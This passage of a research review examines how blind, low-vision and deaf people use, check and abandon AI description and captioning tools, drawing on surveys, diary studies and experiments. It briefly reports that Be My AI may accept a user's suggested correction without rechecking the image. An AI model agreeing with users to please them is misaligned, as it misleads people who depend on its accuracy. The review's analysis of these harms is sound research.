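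The makers' logs would be a better source, and Barak Ventura and colleagues call for researchers to analyze them. They also propose testing whether people are still using a tool after 30, 90 and 365 days. These dates would make studies easier to compare, provided that everyone also agreed on what "still using" means. Suppose 100 blind people install an app on the same day, and its log shows how many of them have opened it recently (the numbers are invented):

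| Days since installing | Opened it in the past week | Opened it in the past four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 80 |
| 90 | 40 | 65 |
| 365 | 30 | 55 |

The maker could check at 30 days, count anyone who had not used the app in the past four weeks, and truthfully report that 20% of users had abandoned it. A critic could take the same log, check at a year, count anyone who had not used the app in the past week, and report 70%. Some of the people counted in that 70% may only want the app when a bank statement comes. Others may have stopped using it in the spring and come back in the fall, which a check on three dates could miss.

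Even a complete log would not show which tasks people had stopped trusting the app with, because they could still open it every day. The survey respondent whose AI tool advised chewing a skin medicine decided to check such information with a person in future, and some participants in field studies of computer-use agents stopped giving the agents certain tasks.

A more serious difficulty is that people usually abandon a device after noticing something wrong with it, and blind users can miss an app's errors. They could well prefer an app that misreads doses to a more careful one that keeps asking for another photo. Judging apps by retention would then favour the one that misreads doses. Barak Ventura and colleagues would also record how often errors occur and how severe they are, which should help if someone who can see the label checks for them.

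### Tools withdrawn by their makers

Sometimes the maker abandons the technology. Microsoft's Soundscape used sound to tell blind people about routes and places around them outdoors. According to Barak Ventura and colleagues, Microsoft discontinued it but kept Seeing AI, although both had strong user support. A community version of Soundscape remains available. Barak Ventura and colleagues also report that Toyota put nearly $300 million into BLAID, a wearable device meant to fill the gaps left by canes, guide dogs and basic GPS, and canceled it before release.

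User surveys are not designed to count these losses. Nobody outside the project had a BLAID to abandon. If a former Soundscape user reported no longer using it, the survey would count them with people who stopped because they disliked it.

This matters more for AI apps than for most older devices. A magnifier keeps working after its manufacturer closes, but an app that sends photos to a company's model stops working when the company turns the model off. The company can also replace the model with one that is more cautious or describes things differently, without changing the app's name. The support of Soundscape's users was not enough to save it, so disabled people may need the power to keep a project going as well as to stop one.

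### Refusal as a decision

Researchers and clinicians have often treated abandonment as a fault to correct in the user. In 1999 Hocking, an occupational therapy researcher in Auckland, observed that most recommendations for reducing abandonment involved training clients and following up with them. Training is useful when someone wants a device and can't work it, but it doesn't help someone who understands the device and doesn't want it.

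Hsueh and colleagues, who studied the families in Seattle, object to measuring success by adoption rates. They cite Dawe, who argued that a single rate hides "large differences among the devices and the populations that use them." They also cite clinical work that describes setting aside a communication device as a deliberate choice. A family may find gestures and a few spoken words quicker at home than a talking device, and keep the device for school.

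Hsueh and colleagues point out that people sometimes keep using a device they find unusable because they have no real choice. An employee might put up with a bad captioning tool because it is the only one their employer has paid for. When that happens, a low abandonment rate is poor evidence that users are satisfied.

Researchers disagree about how to respond to abandonment. Barak Ventura and colleagues want to reduce it and suggest that AI could monitor how people use a tool and offer them personal support. Hsueh and colleagues would rather make it easier for people to choose, including choosing not to use a tool. Both could be right about different people. Someone who gave up on an app because its menus were confusing might welcome a call offering help, but more monitoring would make things worse for someone who stopped because the app stored photos of their mail.

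Researchers can tell these people apart only by asking why they stopped and what they use now. Barak Ventura and colleagues write that insurers often regard abandoned devices as wasted money and may refuse to pay for more. Someone who rejected a device because it was bad could then find it harder to get a better one.

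## Surveys of use, errors and harm

Abandonment figures leave out people who keep using a tool that misleads them, but surveys can record what has gone wrong for them. In a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, 21% of blind and low-vision people who used AI descriptions said that a mistake had hurt them or made their life harder. The true share is probably higher, because people can't report mistakes they never discovered.

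### Who answered

*The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports the foundation's survey of 1,735 US adults who used AI at least occasionally, 1,070 of whom had a disability or health condition. Respondents took part online, by phone or in American Sign Language between July 1 and October 15, 2025. Nineteen disability organizations helped shape the questions.

The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed volunteers rather than a random sample. *New AFB Survey Seeks Better Understanding of AI Usage* invited any adult living in the United States to take part, and Baguhn (2025) also invited the audience at an AI conference in the slides *Expanding the Evidence Base*. Shock and Silverman (2026), in *Working with the Machine*, acknowledge that the respondents had more education than the general population, with 72% holding at least a bachelor's degree. The percentages therefore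 may not hold for blind Americans in general. Comparisons between groups within the survey are somewhat safer.

Respondents also reported a wide range of disabilities. Chronic illness and mental health conditions were the most common; 368 respondents were blind or had low vision, and 88 were deaf or hard of hearing.

A smaller survey, *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2026), covered one use in more detail. It asked 86 blind or low-vision people how they identify packaged products such as food, toiletries and medicines. The researchers recruited through their own mailing lists and those of the National Federation of the Blind and the American Foundation for the Blind, and accepted only screen reader users who regularly used AI to describe images. More than 80% of respondents had a degree.

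### When people choose AI over a person

In the foundation's survey, 79% of BLV respondents used AI descriptions. Hanuschock and Silverman found that 51% of these users used them at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users. The published shares for sighted users add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong, but a small error would not explain such a large difference. Of the BLV users, 93% had AI read text to them, and 76% used it to identify details of objects, such as what was in a can.

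Garg and colleagues asked 86 people when they would turn to AI and when to a sighted person. The table shows how many would rely on AI always or most of the time.

| Task | Mostly rely on AI |
|---|---|
| Reading a food label | 59 |
| Identifying toiletries | 58 |
| Identifying an unknown item at home | 55 |
| Reading a medication label | 39 |
| Checking for allergens | 32 |
| Comparing two products | 27 |
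| Checking an expiration date | 23 |

Thirty-nine survey respondents, over 45% of the sample, mostly use AI for medication labels, although several of the tools warn against it. Forty-six said they leaned toward human help when safety mattered most. These answers need not conflict, since they may have come from largely different people. Some people may also not consider reading the name on a familiar box a safety question.

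Human help was more popular in shops, where 47 people preferred it for finding a particular product. One explained that a person can often guess which part of the store to try.

Nearly half of the respondents needed two to four minutes to get the information they wanted from AI, and most took two or three photos. Apps often told them that a photo was poor without explaining how to improve it. Only six people felt very or extremely confident that they would know what was wrong with a photo. One respondent pointed out that many users have been blind since birth and said that "how to deal with photos completely escapes us."

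### Harm from wrong descriptions

Of 290 blind and low-vision users, 61 (21%) reported harm from a description. Among sighted users, 14 disabled people and 15 nondisabled people reported harm, which Hanuschock and Silverman give as 9% of each group. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a difference this large between blind and low-vision users and sighted users.

Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind users come to more harm because they cannot check a description by looking, and because some of them use AI for financial or medical papers. A simpler explanation is that they use AI descriptions much more often. The researchers asked whether a mistake had *ever* caused harm, and someone who uses descriptions daily has hundreds of chances a year to encounter a bad one, compared with twelve for someone who uses them monthly. Neither of the foundation's reports on descriptions adjusts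 for frequency of use, so any single description might be no more dangerous to a blind user than to a sighted one. Blind users would still suffer more harm overall because they need descriptions every day.

The wording also covered anything that had made life harder, so the 61 people may include some who were only annoyed. The foundation's reports describe two cases in detail, and both were near misses. One was the AI tool's instruction to chew a skin medicine. In the other, a respondent used AI to read and fill in tax forms that did not work with a screen reader. A person who checked the result found errors that would have caused serious filing mistakes.

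A third respondent, who was blind, had to make decisions based on pictures in an automated test for a job. The respondent had ChatGPT describe the pictures, but the descriptions kept changing. Shock and Silverman quote the respondent as saying that this could have contributed to not getting the job.

The foundation's counts of harm differ. In March 2026, Silverman and colleagues reported that AI descriptions had harmed 91 disabled people, but the August report gives 75. For the later analysis, Hanuschock and Silverman removed 73 people whose other answers showed that they did not use AI descriptions, which probably explains the difference. The August figures are better to use.

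### Captions, voice assistants and communication aids

Deaf and hard-of-hearing people reported harm from AI captions about as often as blind and low-vision people did from AI descriptions. Hanuschock and Silverman found that harm from captions was reported by 13 of 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing users (24%), 57 of 473 hearing users with other disabilities (12%) and 14 of 315 nondisabled users (4%). They print 15% for the second group, which does not match their counts. The 24% is imprecise because it comes from only 54 people. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 37%.

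Some of the captioning mistakes were serious. Captions gave one person the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony. Another respondent wrote, "One skipped word almost killed my dog." A third saw captions attribute a racial slur to a coworker who had not said it, which could have harmed the coworker too. Respondents blamed accents, technical terms and background noise, and one said that captions were horrible at transcribing the voices of some communication devices. Of all caption users, 64% thought human captions were better and 14% preferred AI ones.

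Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa make a useful comparison, because people usually find out when an assistant has called the wrong number. In Silverman and colleagues' survey, 121 disabled and 76 nondisabled people described harm from an assistant's mistakes, about 11% of all respondents in each group. So the wide gap between blind and sighted users of descriptions does not seem to arise because disabled people are generally more willing to report harm.

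People with speech disabilities, who were only 31 of the respondents, had a particular problem that the equal shares do not show. Some described an assistant repeatedly misunderstanding them. One person who stutters said the system treats a long pause as the end of a command and acts on half of it.

Only 27 respondents used a communication aid. The researchers asked them about the aid's voice, but not whether its predictions had ever made them say something they didn't mean. Seven rated the voice bad or very bad, and six said it did not represent them at all. Many wanted it to sound more human and express more feeling.

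### The errors people notice

Garg and colleagues asked their 86 respondents to rate how often they met different kinds of error in product descriptions, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Accurate descriptions that left out something important were the most common, averaging 3.8. One woman could learn everything about a lipstick except its color, and another respondent's app identified a can as "beans" without giving the kind. Partly correct descriptions averaged 3.3, inaccurate ones 3.2, ones with extra false details 3.0, and completely invented ones 2.7.

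These ratings measure how often people notice each kind of error, not how often it occurs. Someone who wants to know a lipstick's color will notice if the answer omits it, but a description with one wrong detail sounds complete, so the error is easier to miss. Respondents' apps had mistaken garlic powder for turmeric and confused canned pears with canned peaches. The second mistake could have endangered one respondent's husband, who is very allergic to peaches. Partly correct descriptions may well be more common, relative to incomplete ones, than the ratings suggest.

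More than half of the respondents said they rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person. An app would save little effort if somebody had to confirm every can, but without these checks, people discover many errors only by luck or through the consequences. One respondent wondered why a prescription was taking so long to finish and called the pharmacy to check. Another put on a lotion that left a white film on the skin and learned of it only when somebody mentioned it.

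Knowing a subject helps users catch AI errors. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), an interview study of blind and low-vision people who use generative AI, one participant knew enough about the subject to catch a wrong measurement, which the system had given without any indication that it might be wrong.

### Harm that surveys miss

Undiscovered errors can distort comparisons between groups as well as lower the totals. Suppose, for illustration, that wrong descriptions have harmed 30 of every 100 blind users and 15 of every 100 sighted users. If blind users discover half of their cases and sighted users discover nearly all of theirs, about 15 of every 100 people in each group will report harm. A reader of the survey would conclude that blindness made no difference, although blind users were harmed twice as often.

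Blind users still reported more harm than sighted users in the foundation's survey, 21% against 9%. If they notice a smaller share of errors than sighted users do, as seems likely, the real gap is wider. How much wider depends on how many errors they miss, which a questionnaire can't measure.

Other biases are harder to predict. People who had a bad experience may be more willing to answer a survey about AI, which would raise the reported rate, but those who stopped using AI because of one were not eligible, which would lower it. Some respondents may also blame a description for something it did not cause. The job applicant, for example, might have been turned down for another reason.

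The 21% also can't be converted into an error rate, because someone harmed once in a thousand uses of an app counts the same as someone harmed once in every ten. To find out how often descriptions are wrong, researchers have to compare them with the pictures, as Garg and colleagues do for four models in the second half of their paper.

### Why disabled users trusted descriptions more and captions less

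Hanuschock and Silverman also asked respondents how accurate they thought the tools were. Image descriptions were rated "mostly accurate" by 59% of disabled users and 52% of nondisabled users. Captions received that rating from 50% of disabled users and 59% of nondisabled users.

Silverman and colleagues take this to mean that disabled people are better at detecting errors in captions than in descriptions. There is good reason to expect this of deaf and blind users, because wrong descriptions tend to sound right, whereas a wrong caption often leaves nonsense in the middle of a sentence, which a deaf reader can notice without knowing what the speaker said. If blind users miss more errors, their ratings will be too high, just as their reports of harm are too low.

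However, the ratings are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Of the 527 disabled people who rated captions, 473 could hear, so they could compare the captions with the speech just as nondisabled users could. An ability to spot errors without hearing can't explain their lower ratings. They may depend on captions more and so read them more closely, or captions may transcribe their own speech badly, but the survey doesn't show which.

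Of the 458 disabled people who rated descriptions, 168 could see, and neither report gives separate accuracy ratings for blind and low-vision users. The seven-point difference for descriptions could be due to chance, because only 164 nondisabled people used them.

Blind and sighted people may also have judged the descriptions by different standards. A sighted person can compare a description with the picture, while a blind person may compare it with having no description. A description that gets most of a photo right would then disappoint the sighted person but be very useful to the blind person, so their ratings would differ even if both knew about every error.

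### Privacy from whom

The foundation's researchers asked people who used AI descriptions whether they would rather have AI or a human read them something sensitive. Silverman and colleagues report that 60% of blind and low-vision users preferred AI if the tool neither saved nor shared the images, but only 16% did if it shared them with a technology company. Among sighted users, the share fell from 55% to 21%.

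In the American Foundation for the Blind's *Empowering or Excluding* (2025), a panel of 32 experts agreed that blind and low-vision people might find AI more private than a human reader, as long as the images stayed on the device.

Hanuschock and Silverman contrast these answers with a common assumption that disabled people will give up privacy to get access. When images of their own sensitive papers went to a company, 17% of disabled users still preferred AI, compared with 28% of nondisabled users. Disabled people were slightly more willing to trade privacy away in principle. When the researchers asked all respondents whether privacy mattered more than the independence and efficiency AI offers, 36% of disabled people put privacy first, compared with 43% of nondisabled people.

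Garg and colleagues help explain why "privacy" can lead people either toward AI or away from it. They asked separately about personal privacy (embarrassment in front of another person) and data privacy (what happens to the information afterward). Of the 86 respondents, 48 would mostly use AI when personal privacy mattered most, and 40 would mostly use a human when data privacy mattered most. "If I ask a human, someone will know," one respondent wrote. Another reasoned that a person can pass a secret on to only a limited number of people, while AI gives more companies access to it.

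These preferences are hard to act on with apps that send every photo to a company's model. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) found that many disabled people who were skeptical of generative AI kept using it out of necessity. The foundation's question offered everyone a human reader as the alternative, but a blind person who lives alone may have no one to read them a bank statement.

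## Diary and interview studies of image description in daily life

Diary studies can let researchers compare an app's answers with the pictures, which surveys don't. The app saves each photo with its answer and the user's rating, and researchers review them later. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues did this with VisionPal, an app they made to imitate the commercial ones. About a quarter of its answers to follow-up questions contained something false, yet participants mostly rated it trustworthy.

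### An older model and a newer one

Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024) studied a predecessor of VisionPal in *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*. They gave 16 blind or low-vision people an app that ran on a Microsoft captioning model, which Seeing AI also used. Participants used the app for two weeks and, after each photo, recorded what they had wanted to know, how satisfied they were and how much they trusted the answer. The VisionPal study followed much the same procedure, and Ricardo Gonzalez Penuela worked on both VisionPal and the earlier app.

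| | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Microsoft captioning model | GPT-4o |
| Participants | 16 | 20 |
| Diary entries analyzed | 316 | 551 |
| Could read text aloud | No | Yes |
| Took follow-up questions | No | Yes |
| Average trust | 2.43 of 4 | 3.76 of 5 |
| Average satisfaction | 2.76 of 5 | 4.13 of 5 |

Satisfaction rose a lot, and both studies measured it on the same scale. Trust is harder to compare because both the scale and its wording changed. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues convert the newer score to 3.07 on a four-point scale, which is still well above 2.43. The first scale ran from "not at all" to "to a great extent", and the researchers meant it to capture whether people would act on a description. The second ran up to "extremely trustworthy", so someone could rate an answer as trustworthy but still be unwilling to act on it, for example by taking a pill.

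The newer model is probably the main reason for the better ratings, but it can't be the only one. In 38 entries, people wanted the older app to read text or numbers, which it could not do. It also gave only one description per photo, and people couldn't ask for more. Participants in the first study came from the National Federation of the Blind's mailing lists, while those in the second came from the LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, a San Francisco nonprofit.

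People sometimes got what they needed from the older app even when its descriptions were poor, because they already knew part of the answer. Someone looking for a particular jacket could identify a jacket by touch and needed only a hint about the color. But people could also infer too much from a description. One woman wanted to enter a chapel alone and photographed it to find out whether anyone was inside. The description did not mention people, so she concluded that the chapel was empty. She may have been right, but a captioning model can leave people out even when everything in its description is correct.

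Researchers in both studies also scored the descriptions for accuracy, from 1 to 3. The average rose from 1.96 in the first study to 2.91 in the second. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues present this as a large improvement, and it probably was, but the two scores measure different things. In the first study, Gonzalez and colleagues judged how well a description matched what a sighted person would perceive, so a vague one scored lower. In the second, the researchers counted hallucinations, and any description without one scored 3. "A person holding a box" might score 3 in the second study but be only a partial match in the first. VisionPal also had instructions to describe each photo in one sentence, which gave it few chances to make mistakes.

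### What VisionPal got wrong

Participants asked 626 follow-up questions about 375 of their 551 photos. The researchers judged that 549 of the questions could be answered from the photos, and then graded VisionPal's responses.

| Response | Questions | Share of 549 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
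| Declined to answer | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question | 4 | 0.7% |
| Technical failure | 18 | 3.3% |

The two false categories total 122 responses, or 22% of the questions, which is the figure Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues report. But VisionPal answered only 468 of the questions, and 122 is 26% of those. The 26% figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe an answer, because the 22% figure counts every refusal and crash as a response without errors.

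Neither figure includes the 77 questions that were impossible to answer from the photos, for instance because the photos were too blurred. The right response to such a question is to say that it can't be answered from the photo. VisionPal tended to answer even when text was unreadable, so its error rate across all questions may have been higher than 26%.

VisionPal did worst on questions about text, which were also the most common kind. Of 156, it answered 64 correctly or at least without saying anything false, gave false information in 54, and declined 28, mostly because it classed the content as sensitive. When it answered a question about text, it was wrong in some respect 46% of the time, giving people wrong addresses, cooking temperatures and numbers of servings. It did best on visual features such as color, with 77% correct. It also did badly on questions about location, with false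 information in roughly a third of its answers, but there were only 21 of these questions.

The same model produced near-perfect descriptions and unreliable answers from the same photos. One likely reason is that a one-sentence description could cover whatever was easiest to see, while the answer to a participant's question depended on a particular detail, often a small number on a curved or shiny package.

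### Trust and the errors people found

Participants gave VisionPal low ratings when they noticed its mistakes. One man asked whether there was any blue mold on his cheese. VisionPal answered that none was visible, but a friend who was there could see some, and the man gave the answer a low trust rating. VisionPal gave another participant the wrong airplane seat number. The participant discovered the mistake in the confusion of boarding and gave the lowest satisfaction score.

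If the friend had not been there, the answer about the cheese would probably have got a good rating. The same goes for the medicine strengths that VisionPal misread, since nothing at the moment of rating exposes a wrong dose. Participants gave one of the two lowest trust ratings in only 26 of the 446 entries they completed, although VisionPal gave 122 answers containing something false. These counts aren't directly comparable, because one entry could contain several false answers and 105 entries were incomplete. Still, many false answers must not have led to a low rating.

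Reading text drew more complaints than other uses. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues trace the complaints to VisionPal's inconsistency: it sometimes read a label in full and sometimes summarized it, and it refused some letters unpredictably. The complaints don't show that users sensed how often it made mistakes, because users can't tell just from listening that a cooking time is wrong, as they can with a refusal.

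Users can reasonably give a wrong answer a high rating, though. One man asked about the row of buttons above his airplane seat and had no better description to compare the answer with. The answer was inaccurate, but it helped him start to make sense of the panel, and he thought this sort of information could be life-changing.

### Steering Be My AI

Users who can't easily tell when an answer is wrong might still be able to get answers that are shorter, more relevant and easier to check. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues studied how far 11 blind people could do this with Be My AI. In a lab, the participants practiced five ways of guiding it. They then used it at home for ten days and afterward discussed some of their conversations with it in an interview. The study produced 418 interactions, 363 of them from daily life.

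In daily life, the median interaction with Be My AI contained 10 words from the user and 160 from the app. Hearing 160 words takes about a minute at an ordinary speaking pace, though many screen reader users listen much faster. A woman searching for her TV remote wanted to hear only that it wasn't in the picture, so that she could take the next one, but she had to listen to a description of everything else.

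Most people dealt with this by simply asking a question, which one compared to googling. Of the methods from the lab, asking for "less detail" was easy to understand, and some participants made it more specific by telling the app to mention one thing and nothing around it. Stating a purpose also worked well for some. One man at first relied on his own precise questions but came to prefer telling the app what he was trying to do. He found that it still took his purpose into account when he sent more photos in the same conversation.

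Describing an object's appearance so that the app could find it was popular in the lab but was used in under 7% of the diary interactions. The method would suit someone who has seen the object, but a blind person may not know what it looks like. One woman wasn't sure what her own keychain looked like, and another, looking for a Pop-Tart on a shelf, could say only that it was maybe strawberry.

Participants also devised their own methods. One woman, after the app repeatedly described where things were in the picture, told it that she was blind and could not see the frame. It then began to describe what was next to the object instead. Another put her hand on a bottle, said she was about to send a photo of it, and asked which way to move. Be My AI did not save preferences between conversations, so they would have had to explain this again in the next one.

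Users judged most of the interactions successful. In 286 of the 363 from daily life, they got what they wanted within a few turns. But a few people accepted wrong answers, typically about microwave panels or washing machine knobs, and a success that depends on a wrong answer may not last. Users' feedback to the app was also unreliable. In the lab, one woman called a response "helpful" although it had not helped her find the door. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues suggest that participants may have wanted to be positive about the technology they were testing. A company that counted such replies as approval could overestimate how often its app helps.

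### How people check an answer

Blind users have worked out many ways to test what an app tells them. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the fall of 2023 and asked each to bring examples of answers they felt sure of, answers they doubted and answers in between, which was a sensible way to get past general statements about trust.

Touch and hearing are often the quickest ways to check a description. One app suggested that a package was an ice pop or ice cream bar, but the package's owner could feel three corn cobs under the cellophane. Another person could more or less tell canned beans from canned tomatoes by shaking them. A third asked what color a dress shirt was and was told light blue, but the fabric felt like the lavender one.

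Knowing the place or the subject also helps people notice errors. A regular at a bar got a description from Be My AI that included brands the bar did not sell. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 14 users of the same app, one of whom recognized that the objects it described beside her dogs were not in her home. People who read a lot of scanned text correct some errors without thinking, such as "dot corn" for "dot com" in a web address.

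Some people test the app before they need it. In the 2024 diary study, 38 entries were photos of things the user already knew, which the researchers called tester photos. One man photographed his kitchen sink to check whether the app would mention the dishes, and it didn't. Others photographed the same object from several distances to learn where to hold the phone. People learn from these tests how well the app handles the kinds of picture they try, but it may still fail on other kinds, for example by misreading a prescription after describing a sink well.

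Another way to check an AI's description is to repeat the photo. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*. One usually took three or four pictures from different angles and believed the app if it gave the answer "bottle" three times. Another scanned the barcode on a can first, then checked whether the AI's description matched.

The best way to check an answer may be to act on it where a mistake would do little harm. A school employee had Be My AI read the extension number on a work phone, planning to give the number to family for emergencies. The employee dialed it first and reached the school counselor instead.

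Most people also ask someone who can see. Some make sure to do this for important documents, and others do it in passing. One of Alharbi's interviewees asked drivers from a transport service for disabled people to confirm the color of a shirt. Another doubted Be My AI when it described a vending machine in the staff lounge, but a colleague confirmed that there was one. Asking someone can therefore confirm a correct description that the user doubted, as well as catch errors.

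### Where the checks fail

Retaking a photo helps only with some kinds of error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that glare makes an app misread one photo in five, independently each time. All three of a user's photos would be misread less than 1% of the time, so three matching answers would be good evidence. But if the model can't recognize a brand and always names a more common one, it will give the same wrong name three times, and the user can't tell from the matching answers which case it is.

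Checking a description with a second app has a similar weakness when both apps run on similar models, as Seeing AI and Be My AI now do. When the apps disagree, the user may still not know what is correct. One person photographed a room and was told by one app that an object was a clock and by the other that it was a hat, and wondered whether it was either. Another knew that Be My AI had given the buttons of a grill in the wrong order, but could not use Seeing AI to check because the buttons were marked with symbols instead of text.

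A barcode is better evidence than an image description, because the app looks the product up instead of interpreting the picture. It can confirm that a can contains beans but not when they expire, and it works only if the product is in the database. A man who shopped at a Mexican grocery could spend six minutes finding the barcode on a soda, only to learn that Seeing AI did not recognize the product.

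Users often check a description by questioning the app itself, which is probably the weakest check they use. After Be My AI read the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a man asked whether it actually said $69.99, and the app corrected itself. When one of Sakib's interviewees asked whether a shirt was really red, the app replied that, on closer look, it was maroon. Both corrections may be right, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues point out that the model might simply have agreed with the user without checking the image again. In another conversation, Be My AI kept calling a white cane a hiking pole after the cane's owner questioned this. The app may therefore accept a wrong correction or reject a right one, and the user can't tell from its manner when this has happened.

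*More Than Just Access*, the interview study of 19 users, observes that people can judge an answer best when they already know the subject, and have the least to go on when they need the app most. Even an attentive user can miss an error that fits their expectations. For example, Seeing AI read "10/01" on a work form as a deadline of October 1, when the date was January 10. A user who heard only "October 1" would have no reason to suspect that the app had changed anything.

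Many people therefore sort questions by how much harm a mistake could do. One of Sakib's interviewees would double-check a medicine but did not care whether a can held Coke or Pepsi. Participants in *More Than Just Access* similarly kept financial and medical matters for people they trusted. This policy is reasonable and saves a lot of effort, but it assumes that users can tell beforehand which questions are risky. A seemingly safe question about a can of fruit was risky for the survey respondent whose husband is allergic to peaches.

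Some blind people are less suspicious of AI tools than others from the start. Adnin and Das (2024) interviewed 19 blind people who used tools such as ChatGPT and Be My AI for *I look at it as the king of knowledge*. Sakib and colleagues cite that study as evidence that blind users sometimes treat these tools as authorities. Someone who sees an app as an authority has little reason to check its description of a bottle by taking a second photo.

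### Blaming the photo

When users find that an answer is wrong, they often suspect their own photography. Sakib and colleagues call this "self-blame bias." One of their interviewees said "garbage in, garbage out" and listed ways she might have spoiled a picture, such as bad lighting or standing too close. Several of Alharbi's interviewees had the same thought, and one sometimes wondered whether the inaccuracy came from "my picture taking skills."

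"Bias" may be too strong a word, because the photo is often the problem. In Zamiri Zeraati's study, when an interaction failed because information was missing from the picture or unreadable, sending more photos solved the problem 66% of the time. Six interviews also can't show how common self-blame is, or whether people blame themselves more than the facts warrant. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to determine which wrong answers in a set came from bad photos and compare this with what the users believed.

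A blind user usually can't tell whether an error came from a bad photo or from the model inventing something. Taking another photo makes sense if the first was bad, but if the model invented something, it may only waste time, and the user goes on trusting a model that has just failed. Users who blame themselves for some of the AI's errors may also report fewer of them in surveys.

Apps could help by telling users what is wrong with a picture and how to fix it. Xie and colleagues found that Be My AI identified problems but didn't explain how to fix them. It told one woman that her photo was blurry and asked her to put the label in the frame, which she didn't know how to do. Another participant said a human helper had told her to turn on the lights, whereas she expected an AI to say only that the room was dark.

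Seeing AI gave directions for documents, but it named the visible edge of the page and left users to work out which way to move. One interviewee had learned to move right when the app named the left edge. Others complained that the app never indicated how far to move and that it failed on round bottles. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues propose nine behaviors for visual assistants, including usable camera guidance. Such guidance should also make blame easier to assign, since a user who knows that the label was sharp and in frame has less reason to apologize for a wrong answer.

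### Volunteers, quotas and replaced models

Everyone in the VisionPal diary study, and nearly everyone in the other studies, had used Seeing AI or Be My AI before, so they had had time to learn how to hold a phone and when to doubt an answer. Beginners might take worse photos and believe more of the answers, so they could get more errors than these studies report and be less able to catch them. The studies also leave out people who tried an app once and gave up.

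Taking part in a study also changes how people use an app. VisionPal sent daily reminders, and Zamiri Zeraati's participants had to submit at least 25 interactions, which may have led some of them to photograph things they would normally have ignored. They mostly used the app in familiar places and when they were not in a hurry. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues acknowledge that people who know they are being recorded may avoid certain uses. The VisionPal data come from October to December, when some participants were traveling for the holidays. One person contributed 62 entries and another only five.

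These problems affect which questions people asked more than whether the answers were right. The count of 122 false answers is reliable in that respect because researchers compared each answer with its photo. But a photo may not show the whole object. If mold was on the far side of the cheese, "no visible mold" would be correct for the photo, and someone could still eat moldy cheese.

Interviews, like surveys, miss errors that participants never discovered, so an interview study collects only the cases in which checking worked. The cases of the corn cobs and the counselor's phone line are good evidence that blind users can catch mistakes, but they don't show how often this happens. An experiment can measure that by planting errors and counting how many people notice them.

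The models have changed as well. VisionPal used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and all of Alharbi's interviewees used Seeing AI, while only seven of the 26 used Be My AI. Newer models may well read labels better, so the 26% error rate may not hold for today's apps. *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, 2025), based on interviews with 20 blind screen reader users, lists constantly changing capabilities among the difficulties of these tools. A user who has spent months learning what an app gets wrong may have to start again after an update, possibly without knowing that the app has changed.

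Users would still need to check a more accurate model's answers, but they might get out of the habit. The VisionPal participant who stopped cross-checking did so because the answers had kept turning out right. With a more accurate model, more people would have that experience, and those who stopped checking would miss the remaining errors. They could still be better off overall if the model made so few errors that missing all of them did less harm than missing half of a larger number.

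## Experiments on whether blind users notice wrong descriptions

In the most direct experiment on whether blind people notice wrong descriptions, participants caught about half of an app's mistakes and did no better on a second try. Other experiments have tested ways to make people doubt wrong descriptions without doubting every description.

### Explaining away a wrong caption

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues asked six blind Twitter users to go through 14 tweets with pictures that Microsoft software had captioned. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that some captions would be wrong and explained that opening phrases such as "I'm 98% sure" gave the software's confidence.

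In one tweet, Hillary Clinton promised to prove wrong anyone who thought "our best days are behind us." The photo showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption, marked as not very confident, described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman decided the skateboarder must be an older man, which would fit the message. In another tweet, the New York Times asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. The picture showed two copies of the statue of David, one with an arm around the other, but the caption described a person holding a tennis racquet. One man suggested the tennis player might be gay, and another thought the article would explain the racquet.

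These guesses were reasonable, since pictures on Twitter are often jokes or metaphors and an odd one may still be real. But participants hardly used the warnings. The man who wondered about the racquet called the confidence levels the least useful information he had heard. He was prepared for a small error, such as a badminton paddle instead of a racquet, but not for a caption that had nothing to do with the picture.

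People's accounts of their own caution were also unreliable. The woman who imagined the older skateboarder said she trusted captions only 50% and had her daughter check photos before she retweeted them. But she then admitted she would probably have retweeted Clinton's message, thinking it was a photo of a skateboarder.

### Wording that stressed doubt

MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 visually impaired Twitter users in the United States. Each person rated captions for ten tweets. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four ways of expressing the software's confidence, here for a photo of a cat:

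| | Stressing that the caption may be right | Stressing that it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In numbers | "There's an 80% chance that's..." | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but..." |
| In words | "I'm really confident that's..." | "There's a small chance I could be wrong, but..." |

Numbers and words worked about equally well. Overall trust averaged 3.9 out of 5, and no wording changed it significantly. But when captions clashed with the tweet, as the skateboarder caption did, people who heard wording that stressed doubt trusted them less (1.8 versus 2.0 on a three-point scale) and found them less helpful for understanding the image (3.4 versus 3.8 out of 5). The effect sizes (r) were 0.17 and 0.16; by convention, about 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.

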